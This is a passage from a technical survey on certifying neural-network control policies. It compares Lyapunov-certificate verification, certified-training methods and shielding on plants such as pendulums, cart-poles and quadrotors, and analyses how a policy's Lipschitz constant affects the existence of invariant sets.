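Splitting needs many more cells when V falls slowly or the plant has many states. If each step shrinks the state by only 1%, the condition becomes w < a/99, so the cells must be eleven times narrower. That takes about eleven times as many cells in one dimension and 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, times as many in six. Tools such as α,β-CROWN need fewer cells because their linear bounds preserve part of the link between the two values, but their cell count grows in the same way.

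When the verifier runs out of time, researchers have to lower the threshold or shrink the box, which makes the certified set smaller even if nothing is wrong with the policy or the certificate.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem during training. Earlier methods train on individual states where the condition fails, which removes the violations but may leave a network that is hard to bound. This method divides the training box into cells and trains the network to lower the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each cell. After every pass, it splits each cell that still fails along the axis that reduces the training loss most. On the planar quadrotor, the number of cells grew from about 46,000 to 29 million in 1.5 hours. The bounds were tight enough to verify 95.6% of the final cells without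 further splitting, and α,β-CROWN split the rest until it had proved the condition everywhere.

The order of splitting also mattered. On the eight-state lidar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN finished in 0.8 hours when it started from the cells left over from training, but hadn't finished after 12 hours when it started from the undivided box. The policy, certificate, threshold and condition were the same in both runs. With a 12-hour limit, only the run that started from the training cells would have given a certificate at that threshold.

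Continuous-time plants make the bounds looser. The verifier has to bound V̇, the product of the gradient of V and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. The gradient of a network also contains the derivatives of its activation functions. For a tanh unit, the derivative is 1 − tanh², a bell-shaped curve. Bounding tanh and the square separately gives a loose result, so Li and colleagues bound this curve directly with straight lines above and below it.

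When the verifier finds a counterexample, it moves c₁ or c₂ just far enough to exclude it, instead of bisecting. The band only narrows, so every cell that has already passed remains valid.

With these changes, α,β-CROWN verified the pendulum in 3.6 seconds, while dReal took 1,480. It verified the cart-pole in 21 hours, while dReal returned no answer. Li and colleagues couldn't verify the full condition for plants with six states. On the planar quadrotor, even the proof for the thin band at V = 0.2 took 58 hours. A gradient attack found no violation up to V = 0.89, so the provable set is smaller than the set that passes empirical checks. Loose bounds probably explain the gap, but the attack may have missed violations.

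### Certified volumes under different training methods

Newer training methods have certified much larger sets on the same plants. The first three columns of results below come from Shi and colleagues, who estimated the volumes by counting grid points inside the certified sets. The last column comes from Li and colleagues.

| Plant | Volume of the fixed box | Wu and colleagues | Yang, Dai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues, expanding box |
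|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, torque up to 8.15 mgl | 576 | 53 | 239 | 505 | 2,947 |
| Pendulum, torque up to 1.02 mgl | 576 | – | 187 | 458 | 1,169 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 36 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 122 |
| Cart-pole | 16 | 0.037 | – | 1.35 | 306 |
| Planar quadrotor | 2,714 or 5,429 | – | 3.29 | 54.4 | 6.6 million, not proved |

On the pendulum with the strong motor, the certified share of the ±12 box rose from 9% to 41% and then 88%. Shi and colleagues' set nearly filled the box, so no method that stays inside it could certify a set even 15% larger. Li and colleagues' set is five times as large as the box.

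Li and colleagues enlarge the box during training instead of fixing it. For the pendulum, they start with a small box of ±1 rad and ±2 rad/s. At regular intervals they simulate trajectories from the current estimate of the region, keep those that converge, and stretch the box to include the farthest states those trajectories visit. They then enlarge it by a constant factor, since trajectories that head straight for the equilibrium stay inside the current box. In an example run, the final box was ±30 rad and ±120 rad/s.

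The choice of training states also matters. On the cart-pole, the region took up less than 1% of the final box, so almost all random samples would land outside it. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient steps to collect one batch of states where V is below a threshold close to 1 and another where V is as close to 1 as possible. In Zubov's equation, V = 1 marks the edge of the region of attraction, so the first batch represents the inside and the second the outside. When they sampled states randomly instead, no cart-pole or quadrotor run passed any of their checks.

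These volumes don't measure conservatism directly, because each method trains its own policy and the models differ. Li and colleagues treat the plants in continuous time, while the others use discrete time steps. The size of a set also depends on the target its designers choose. Shi and colleagues add a loss term that pushes V down until a chosen share of random states falls below the threshold. They set that share between 60% and 90% for the pendulum and path tracking, and at 10% for the larger plants. The cart-pole set fills 8.4% of its box, just under the 10% target.

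Some of the added volume has little practical value. A speed of 120 rad/s is 19 turns per second, far faster than most engineers would need a balancing rod to spin.

Results also vary between runs. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods' code five times per plant. On the strong-motored pendulum, they got a mean area of 71 for the method of Yang, Dai and colleagues, while Shi and colleagues report 239 for the same method. For the method of Shi and colleagues, Li and colleagues got 488, close to the published 505. A factor of two or three between methods may therefore come from the training run, but the factor of more than 200 on the cart-pole can't plausibly come from that.

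The quadrotor figures need the most care. Yang, Dai and colleagues list a tilt limit of 90 degrees for the box, while Shi and colleagues list 180, which doubles the box's volume and may partly explain their larger certified set. Li and colleagues report a volume of 6.6 million, with a standard deviation of 4.7 million over five runs, and checked the set with a gradient attack that found no violation. That volume is about 120,000 times the one Shi and colleagues certified, but it corresponds to a set only seven times as wide in each of the six dimensions.

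For the twelve-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues had to rely on simulation alone. More than a million simulated trajectories starting in the estimated region all converged, so at 95% confidence fewer than about three in a million of its states fail. Yet a longer gradient attack could often find states in the region where V doesn't decrease. The policy apparently brings the quadrotor back from nearly everywhere in the region, but this V can't certify the region, and a better verifier would only confirm the violations.

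## How often do invariance proofs succeed for trained policies?

Every coverage figure so far comes from a proof that succeeded. How often proofs succeed depends mainly on what researchers may change after a failure. If the policy is fixed, they can only try another invariant set or give the verifier more time, and no proof can succeed if the policy is unsafe. In joint training, a program changes both the policy and the certificate after each failed attempt. With a shield, researchers leave the network unchanged and prove that a simpler controller that can overrule it keeps the system safe. Papers report success rates for all three setups, so the meaning of a 100% rate depends on the setup.

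### Finished policies

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a dynamical system safe for unlimited time. They used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train networks on bouncing ball, cart-pole and cruise control tasks. At each step, the network picks one of a few fixed actions.

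The method needs no certificate function. It builds the invariant set forwards from the initial states:

1. Start with X₀, the set of allowed initial states.
2. Compute a set X₁ that contains every state the closed loop can reach from X₀ in one step, then X₂ from X₁, and so on.
3. Stop when some X_k lies inside the union of the earlier sets.

That union is invariant, because the successor of any state in it is also in it. If it contains no forbidden state, the policy is safe forever from every state in X₀. If one of the sets contains a forbidden state, the program stops without an answer, because the sets are larger than the reachable ones and the system may never enter that state. The program may also run forever without reaching step 3.

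Each set is a union of template polyhedra. The designer picks a list of directions δ, and each polyhedron is defined by a bound δ·x ≤ b in each direction. To find the next set, a mixed-integer solver maximizes δ·x⁺ for every direction and every action the network might output. Boxes are the special case where the directions are the coordinate axes.

The choice of directions can decide whether the proof succeeds. In the cruise control task, a lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s and the policy makes the car behind speed up or slow down by 1 m/s². The cars start 20 to 40 meters apart and must never touch. Bacci and colleagues verified one trained network with three templates:

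- **Boxes** failed because they store a separate range for each car's position. If the lead car is always 20 meters ahead and is somewhere between 100 and 130 meters along the road, the box lets the other car be anywhere from 80 to 110 meters. It therefore includes a crash that can't happen.
- **Octagons** also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, so they keep track of the gap. But they bound each car's position too, and the cars drive on forever, so every new set lies further down the road and the sequence never closes.
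- **A custom template** bounds the gap and ignores the cars' absolute positions. With it, the proof succeeded.

The successful invariant set extends along the whole road, so its volume is infinite and a coverage ratio would be meaningless.

The method verified agents on all three plants, and one template per plant was enough to verify several agents. An alternative built on range analysis, which bounds the network's outputs, failed in every case. Bacci and colleagues trained their agents with various loss functions and settings and used the verifier to find which settings gave safe behavior. The share of agents that pass in such an experiment depends on how many are safe and how many of those the method can prove safe.

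A successful proof covers only the chosen initial states, X₀. A proof for gaps of 20 to 40 meters doesn't show whether the policy is safe from a gap of 15 meters, because the method doesn't compute the largest safe set. Enlarging X₀ until the proof fails would roughly show how far the guarantee extends.

Yang, Hu and colleagues used a separately trained value function to certify their robot dog's finished neural policy, but one policy isn't enough to estimate how often such proofs succeed.

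### Why some proofs will always fail

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers policies with memory, such as recurrent networks, and systems in which several agents act at once. It states the requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the agent always stays in this region" or "the agent eventually reaches its target".

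A claim about a fixed number of steps is decidable if linear inequalities with on-off variables can describe the policy and plant. Because t steps need only about t times as many variables as one step, the question becomes a finite mixed-integer problem. For unlimited time, the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

Hosseini and colleagues' program combines three partial methods. It follows the system for a limited number of steps, looks for paths that loop back on themselves, and searches for an invariant set. They used it to verify claims with no time limit in environments from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two public collections of reinforcement learning tasks. Any sound verifier must leave some cases open, so a missing proof alone doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

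Invariance is harder to prove for policies that choose their actions at random. A softmax output layer gives every action a positive probability, so in the cruise control task such a policy could accelerate at every step until the cars collide. It therefore has no invariant set that excludes crashes. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) instead computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The method groups states into regions, bounds the probability of each action in each region, and splits regions where those bounds are too wide to be useful.

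Such a bound can't replace an invariance proof, because the risk of failure accumulates over time. A policy with a 1% chance of failing in every 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps.

The yearly ARCH competition, in which research groups run verification tools on shared problems, has a category for systems with neural controllers. In most of its tasks, the tool must determine whether the system avoids a forbidden region or reaches a target within a fixed time. A tool can solve such a task even if the system fails one second later, so the number of solved tasks isn't a success rate for invariance proofs.

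There is also no shared test set for proofs that hold for unlimited time. Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge, and their comparison of tools is for single decisions. For example, the tool PREMAP took 32 seconds to find 75.5% of the inputs for which a cart-pole policy violates a given property. That percentage is also called coverage, but it is not the share of a safe region that a proof covers.

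### Policies that run close to their constraints

Imitation learning often copies a model predictive controller, which tends to operate right up to its constraints. Invariance is then harder to prove, because a small copying error can make the learned policy unsafe.

In the earlier example of a mass on a line, with the same motor, suppose the original controller moves the mass from rest at position 0 to the limit at position 1 as fast as possible. It accelerates to position 0.5, where the speed is 1, then brakes at full force and stops exactly at 1. A network that copies this behavior but brakes with 10% too little force stops at 1.056, past the limit. No proof can succeed for this starting state, even if the network's average error over all training states is tiny.

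The usual remedy is to give the original controller a tighter limit. If it aims to stop at 0.9, it starts braking at 0.45 and stops at 0.95, which is safe. But tightening the limits on both sides reduces the area of the largest safe set by about 15%.

Detailleur and colleagues' proof for such an imitator, on the balancing robot, didn't have to cover every state from which the original controller works. A success rate for such policies would depend strongly on how much of the original region the proof has to include. Proofs that use the Lipschitz constant to allow for imitation errors also require choosing how much to include.

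### Training until a proof passes

Joint training has higher success rates because the program can change the policy until the proof works. Li and colleagues ran their own method and three earlier ones five times per plant, with different random seeds. The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded on each of the seven plants for which they completed formal proofs. A dash means the earlier method didn't cover the plant or the comparison has no result for it.

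| Plant | States | Wu and colleagues | Yang, Dai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, controlled | 2 | – | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Double integrator | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | – | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
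| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 | – | 1 | 5 |

Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the certified sets. On the cart-pole, Wu and colleagues' method succeeded as often as Li and colleagues' method, but the sets it certified were thousands of times smaller.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 100% for five successes in five runs and 5% to 85% for two successes in five. On the weak-motored pendulum, the gap between five successes and two could therefore be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 8% of the time.

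The evidence is stronger when the plants are pooled. Li and colleagues' method succeeded in all 35 runs, while Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in 22 of 35. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, a split that uneven would happen about three times in 100,000. On the six plants shared with Yang, Dai and colleagues, Li and colleagues' method succeeded in 30 of 30 runs and Yang, Dai and colleagues' method in 25 of 30, a difference that would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

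Besides luck, tuning could explain the difference. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods need carefully tuned initial controllers, so the developers of those methods might have got better results.

The published table also lists 100% success for four larger plants, but by weaker standards. For three six-state aircraft models, success means that a gradient attack found no violation of the conditions. For the twelve-state quadrotor, it means only that simulated trajectories converged. If only formal proofs count, the method succeeded on 7 of 11 plants, or in 35 of 55 runs.

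Li and colleagues mark these plants clearly, but a plant on which a method fails completely may never appear in a paper. If a team tries ten plants and publishes only the six on which training works, its table shows a 100% success rate, although the method worked on 60% of the plants. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many plants the team tried.

### Policies that pass every simulation

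Li and colleagues also tested their training method with parts removed. The first of its two stages trains the policy and V together on the sampled states described earlier. The second searches for counterexamples to the Lyapunov conditions and trains both networks to remove them.

After the first stage alone, the cart-pole and planar quadrotor policies passed the simulation check in every run but never passed the gradient attack check. After both stages, they passed both checks in every run, and the cart-pole policy also passed the formal proof. Policies trained with only the second stage failed every check on both systems, because without a good starting point counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them.

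The 100% and 0% results are compatible because the simulation tests whether the system converges, while the attack tests whether V proves that it does. A system can converge from everywhere and still fail the attack. Suppose each step rotates the state by 90 degrees around the equilibrium and shrinks it by 10%. Every trajectory converges, but with V = x₁² + 4x₂², a step from (1, 0) to (0, 0.9) raises V from 1 to 3.24, so the attack succeeds. With V = x₁² + x₂², the system would pass because V falls by 19% at every step.

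The first-stage policies may therefore have been safe but paired with a poor V, or they may have failed from small pockets of states that the simulations missed. Li and colleagues say that almost all trajectories converge after the first stage, which is consistent with both explanations. The second stage can't distinguish them either, because it changes the policy and V together. Freezing the policy after the first stage and retraining only V would help. If the proof then succeeded, the first-stage policy must already have been good enough.

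The 0% also doesn't measure how large the violations were. A run fails if V increases at any state, even if the violating region fills only a millionth of the certified set.

Engineers can often judge a finished policy only by simulation. In this experiment, perfect simulation results didn't predict whether a proof would succeed, because policies from the first stage and from the full method did equally well in simulation.

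### Starting from a linear controller

Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that 59 of 60 runs succeeded within the 15-minute limit, across six certificates and two plants. The success rate was 80% for one combination of certificate and plant and 100% for the rest.

In these runs, the policy first learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, which already stabilizes the plant near its equilibrium, and then trains together with the certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli adopted this order because joint training from random initial weights often fails to converge. The success rate therefore applies to small policies that start by imitating a good linear controller, on plants with two states. The rate could be much lower for a policy that has learned by trial and error to swing up a pendulum with a weak motor, because such a policy may behave very differently from a linear controller.

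A success can also take several attempts. When verification fails, the program adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, trains for another 500 epochs and repeats the verification. On the pendulum, the PLNet and quadratic certificates passed on the first attempt in every run, while the other four needed five to nine attempts on average. There would be only one attempt with a finished policy.

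The time limit also affects the success rate. In a separate experiment without a limit, one path-tracking run spent more than 14 minutes in joint training before its proof passed. It would have counted as a failure under a 10-minute limit.

### Shielding the policy with a simpler program

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) build a much simpler controller that imitates the network, prove that this controller is safe rather than the network itself, and use it as a shield.

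For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the simple controller is the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω. To find the two coefficients, the program starts both at zero and makes two versions, one changed slightly in a random direction and the other in the opposite direction. It simulates both and moves the coefficients towards the version that imitates the network more closely, with a large penalty for unsafe states.

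Next, the program looks for a barrier function, a polynomial E that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every initial state, and never increases from one step to the next. The set where E ≤ 0 is the shield's invariant set. Because the simple controller is linear, finding E is much easier than verifying a network with hundreds of neurons, and a sum-of-squares solver can do it.

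If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method halves the region of initial states around a sampled point and searches for a new controller there. It repeats this around initial states that no invariant set covers yet, until the sets together cover every initial state. The resulting program has several branches, each with its own controller and invariant set. A pendulum that may lean at most 23 degrees needed three branches.

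When the system runs, the shield predicts where the network's next action would lead. If that state is inside the combined invariant set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller acts and keeps the system inside the set. The backup policy of Yun and colleagues has a similar role, but it is a neural network.

Zhu and colleagues found a safe program for all 15 of their plants, which have between 2 and 18 state variables. They also ran each network without a shield from 1,000 initial states, for 5,000 steps each. Seven networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. The table shows the other eight.

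| Plant | States | Network failures in 1,000 runs | Shield interventions | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, simple program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 375 | 644 |
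| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

In this experiment, even a perfect verifier could have proved at most 7 of the 15 finished networks (47%) safe from all the required initial states, because the other eight failed in simulation. The shields succeeded on all 15 because they don't require the network to be safe.

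The 15 of 15 success rate also calls for some caution. Even if the plants were a random sample, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. They aren't random, and five are linear systems, for which such proofs are relatively easy. The proofs also apply to approximate models, which replace functions such as sine with polynomials and advance time in steps of 0.01 seconds.

Using the simple program alone would also be safe, but it took longer to settle than the shielded network on every plant, and 3.5 times as long on the self-driving car.

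If a shield's invariant set is too small, the shield overrules actions that would have been safe. On the oscillator, the shield acted in about 2% of steps; 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 26% were unnecessary. On the platoon of eight cars, every intervention happened in a truly unsafe situation. Interventions far outnumbered failures because the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction.

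Zhu and colleagues tested how the degree of the polynomial E affects the proof on three plants, with a two-hour limit. The shields intervened far more often in this test than in the main experiment, so only the comparison between degrees is useful.

| Plant | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no proof | 40,542 interventions | 30,787 interventions |
| Self-driving car | no proof | 128,851 interventions | 123,671 interventions |
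| Platoon of 8 cars | 43,952 interventions | 37,990 interventions | no proof |

A higher degree allows more flexible invariant sets, so the network is overruled less often. On the pendulum, going from degree 4 to degree 8 removed a quarter of the interventions, but on the 16-state platoon, the degree 8 proof could not be completed within the limit. Degree 2 failed on the two smaller plants because its sets were too simple to cover the initial states while excluding the unsafe ones, so only degree 4 worked on all three plants.

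Shields can also be easier to update than networks. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 0.15 meters, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Building a new shield took 239 seconds, and it prevented all the failures with eight interventions. Without a shield, no proof could have succeeded, because the network was unsafe with the longer pole.

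## How does a controller's smoothness decide whether an invariant set exists?

A verifier can only certify an invariant set that the closed loop has. Whether one exists depends partly on the policy's Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest ratio of a change in the policy's output to the change in state that causes it. If this constant is too small or too large, the closed loop may have no invariant set.

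### One plant at every gain

Consider a plant with one state and a limited input:

x⁺ = 2x + u,  |u| ≤ 1.

Without control, the state doubles at every step. At x = 1 the strongest input, −1, just holds the state in place, and from any larger x the state grows whatever the input. If the constraint is |x| ≤ 2, the maximal control-invariant set is therefore the interval [−1, 1].

Let the policy be u = −sat(kx), where sat clips its argument to the range from −1 to 1. The gain k is the policy's Lipschitz constant. Two ReLU neurons compute this policy exactly, because sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1. The closed loop is

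x⁺ = (2 − k)x  if |x| ≤ 1/k,
x⁺ = 2x − 1  if x > 1/k,

and the mirror image for x < −1/k.

| Gain k | Motion near 0 | Invariant intervals [−c, c] |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | states move away | only c = 0 |
| 1 | states stay where they are | every c up to 1 |
| between 1 and 3 | states converge to 0 | every c up to 1 |
| 3 | states change sign at every step | every c up to 1 |
| above 3 | states move away, changing sign | c = 0, and c from 1 − 2/k to 1 |

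When the gain k is below 1, the factor 2 − k is greater than 1, and the input reaches its limit only beyond x = 1, where even the full input can't bring the state back. Every state except 0 moves away from 0, so {0} is the only bounded invariant set.

When k is between 1 and 3, the factor 2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so small states shrink. When the state x is between 1/k and 1, the input is at its limit and the state moves to 2x − 1. This is less than x because x < 1, and greater than −x because x > 1/3. Every state strictly inside [−1, 1] therefore converges to 0.

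When the gain k is above 3, a small state overshoots to the other side and ends up further from 0 than it started. The worst overshoot starts at x = 1/k and lands at −(1 − 2/k), so no narrower interval [−c, c] can be invariant. The true safe region is still [−1, 1], but a proof has to choose c between 1 − 2/k and 1, a range that shrinks as k grows. At k = 100, a certificate can succeed for 98% or more of the region but not for 95%. No Lyapunov function exists above a gain of 3, because 0 repels nearby states, but V(x) = |x| − 1 is still a valid safety certificate.

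A tighter constraint can leave no invariant interval. Suppose the state must satisfy |x| ≤ 0.7. At k = 6.6 the worst overshoot is 0.697, and the policy keeps the whole interval safe. At k = 6.7 the overshoot is 0.701, and the safe region contains no interval, however short, because the loop stretches every interval. An interval that contains neither of the points ±1/k at least doubles in length at each step. One that contains a single such point folds there but still grows by a factor of at least 1.4. Every interval therefore grows until it contains both points, and the next step takes part of it beyond 0.7. A 1.5% increase in the gain reduces the safe region from the whole interval to infinitely many scattered points, such as 0 and 0.5.

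### The least slope a policy needs

The lower limit applies to every policy on this plant, however many neurons it has. If π has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, then for any two states x and y

|x⁺ − y⁺| ≥ 2|x − y| − |π(x) − π(y)| ≥ (2 − L)|x − y|.

If π(0) = 0, setting y = 0 gives |x⁺| ≥ (2 − L)|x|, so every state except 0 moves away from 0. Without that assumption, the inequality still rules out every bounded invariant set with more than one state, because the loop stretches the set's width by a factor greater than 1 and the set can't contain its own successors.

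For a plant x⁺ = ax + bu with a > 1, the same argument gives a minimum slope of (a − 1)/|b|. The pendulum has a similar limit. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's set-up, gravity's torque on a slightly leaning rod rises by about 0.74 Nm per radian, so a policy whose torque changes by less than that can't bring back a rod that leans slightly at rest. Capping the Lipschitz constant lets the proof use fewer cells, but the cap must stay above this limit or there will be no invariant set to certify.

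The shape of the activation function also affects the size of the invariant set. Holding the state at x = 1 takes an input of −1, which the policy u = −tanh(kx) never reaches. The largest invariant interval under this policy ends at the positive solution of x = tanh(kx), which is 0.66 for k = 1.2 and 0.96 for k = 2. Under the clipped policy, all of [−1, 1] is invariant at both gains. Clipping a network's output at the motor's limits, as Yang, Dai and colleagues do, avoids this loss.

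### Steep policies and small disturbances

Now add a disturbance w of size at most d, so that x⁺ = 2x + u + w. At the edge c of an interval, the state can move to 2c − 1 + d, which is within the interval only if c ≤ 1 − d. The worst overshoot becomes 1 − 2/k + d, which must also be at most c. Together with the minimum slope, these conditions leave an invariant interval exactly when

1/(1 − d) ≤ k ≤ 1/d.

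The range of gains that allow an invariant set narrows from both ends as the disturbance d grows. A gain of 2 tolerates the largest disturbance, up to d = 0.5. Gains of 1.25 and 5 both tolerate up to 0.2, and a gain of 100 tolerates only 0.01.

In the limit of infinite gain, the policy switches from 1 to −1 as x passes 0. This policy keeps [−1, 1] invariant, but any disturbance, however small, can push the state out of the set. So can a small sensor error. If the state is 0.01 and the sensor reads −0.01, the policy applies +1 and the state moves to 1.02, then 1.04, 1.08 and so on. At a gain of 2, the same error moves the state to only 0.04.

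In discrete time, a discontinuous policy can have a valid invariance proof, because each state has exactly one successor and the induction over steps doesn't use continuity. But the proof doesn't extend to a slightly different plant. Model predictive control has the same problem. According to *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024), such a controller can stabilize the plant and yet have zero robustness, meaning that arbitrarily small disturbances can destabilize the loop or make its optimization problem infeasible. If the controller comes from a convex problem, as in the scheme described there, the loop tolerates sufficiently small errors.

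A closed loop with two state variables shows that a stable system can have zero robustness. Let r be the distance of the state (x₁, x₂) from the origin. If x₁ is not zero, the next state is (0, r). If x₁ is zero, the next state is the origin. Every trajectory reaches the origin within two steps, and every disc around the origin is invariant. Now suppose a disturbance adds 0.01 to x₁ at every step. Then x₁ is never zero again, and r² grows by 0.0001 per step. A state that starts 0.5 from the origin leaves the unit disc after about 7,500 steps.

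Whether a certificate detects this depends on the exact decrease condition. The function V = r² + x₁² falls at every step of the undisturbed loop, so it satisfies the basic condition V(x⁺) < V(x). But when x₁ isn't zero, the drop is only x₁², which vanishes as x₁ approaches zero. No continuous V satisfies the stricter condition used by Yang, Dai and colleagues, which requires V to shrink by a fixed fraction κ at each step. States close to (0, r) at the same distance from the origin move to (0, r), so V(0, r) would have to be at most (1 − κ) times values arbitrarily close to V(0, r).

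Some discontinuous policies are less fragile. *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization* constructs discontinuous policies in continuous time that withstand external disturbances, though measurement errors can still make them chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth at a discontinuity. *Stability and stabilization* describes how to remedy this by keeping the chosen direction for a minimum time, even if it might be wrong, until the state is safely away from the discontinuity.

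### What this means for neural networks

The output of a ReLU or tanh network can't jump. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the fact that the slope of each of these activations lies between 0 and 1, so a network's Lipschitz constant is finite and at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices. But a network trained to imitate an expert whose output jumps will have a steep slope near the jump. If the expert's output goes from 1 to −1 between two training states a distance of 0.02 apart, a network that fits both has a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them.

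In the scalar example, the clipped policy with k = 100 matches the switching expert at 99% of the states in [−1, 1] and tolerates disturbances up to 0.01. With k = 5, it matches the expert at only 80% of those states but tolerates disturbances up to 0.2. The policy with the lower imitation error has the smaller margin in this example, so imitation loss is a poor guide to whether a set will remain invariant on the real machine.

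### Nagumo's condition

In continuous time, smoothness also affects whether the invariance argument is valid. The condition for invariance is that the velocity does not point out of the set at any point on its boundary. This condition goes back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) made available in English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The check on the faces of a box, described earlier, applies this condition.

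Nagumo's condition is both necessary and sufficient for a closed set to be invariant, provided that exactly one trajectory starts from each state. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, mention ẋ = x^(1/3) as a system without this property. Take the set x ≤ 0. The velocity is zero at its boundary point, x = 0, so Nagumo's condition holds. One trajectory stays at 0 forever, but another, x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2), also starts at 0 and leaves the set immediately. The second trajectory is possible because the slope of x^(1/3) is infinite at 0. A locally Lipschitz system, meaning one with a finite Lipschitz constant around every state, has only one trajectory from each state. A smooth plant with a ReLU or tanh policy is locally Lipschitz, so Nagumo's condition is necessary and sufficient for its closed sets.

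A safety filter like that of Yun and colleagues, which solves an optimization problem at every state, can undo this. Mestres and colleagues analyze a quadratic program with four inputs, first published by Stephen Robinson. Its data are smooth, and at every state some input strictly satisfies all the constraints. The solution is continuous, but its slope between the states (s, s²/2) and (s, 0) is 1/s, which grows without limit as s approaches 0. Mestres and colleagues use one component of this solution as the vertical velocity of a point that moves right at speed ½. The set x₂ ≤ 0 satisfies Nagumo's condition but is not invariant, because although one trajectory from the origin follows the edge of the set, another, (t/2, t²/8), leaves it.

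With a single input and constraints linear in that input, a quadratic program of this kind has a locally Lipschitz solution if every state has an input that strictly satisfies the constraints. If some state has no such input, the solution can jump. For example, minimizing ½u² − 2u subject to xu ≤ 0 gives u = 2 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0, and no input strictly satisfies the constraint at x = 0.

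Invariance can be proved without unique trajectories. Mestres and colleagues show that if the closed loop is continuous and a barrier function h satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh in an open region around the set, every trajectory that starts in the set stays inside. Wang's barrier condition gives this guarantee because it also covers states outside the certified set. In the example ẋ = x^(1/3), the condition fails for h = −x just outside the set, where the trajectory drifts away. *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (2019) also stresses that without this kind of regularity, invariance depends on the system's behavior outside the set.

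### The obstacle argument

If a robot can move in any direction on a plane with a round obstacle, no continuous policy can bring it to one goal from every free position. Suppose a rubber band surrounds the obstacle, and each point of the band moves as the robot would from there. If every point reached the goal, the whole band would eventually gather close to the goal. But because the band deforms continuously and never crosses the obstacle, it always surrounds it, so at least one point never reaches the goal.

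The argument applies only to convergence, since a policy that stands still keeps every free position safe. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) notes that continuous policies can still bring almost every state to the goal. On a sphere, which describes the directions a camera can point in, a single forbidden zone creates no obstruction, because the rest of the sphere can be flattened into a plane. With two or more zones, the obstruction returns. The obstruction affects Lyapunov certificates in particular, because their certified set lies inside the region of attraction and so can't surround an obstacle, whereas a barrier function can certify a ring-shaped set.

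Continuity can also make a controller unsafe when the vehicle can't stop. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that constraint violations can be unavoidable under a continuous policy when a vehicle has to pass an obstacle in the middle of the road. The policy steers left when the vehicle is left of the center line and right when it is right of the line, so somewhere in between it must steer straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

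The width of the dangerous strip depends on the policy's slope. Suppose the obstacle is 2 meters wide, the vehicle will reach it in 3 seconds, and the policy moves the vehicle sideways at sat(ky) meters per second, where y is its offset from the center line. The vehicle then hits the obstacle if it starts within about 5 centimeters of the center line when k = 1, or within about 3 micrometers when k = 5. No finite slope removes the strip, so a proof that covers the whole starting line must fail, even at k = 5, where 10,000 random test runs would almost certainly find no collision.

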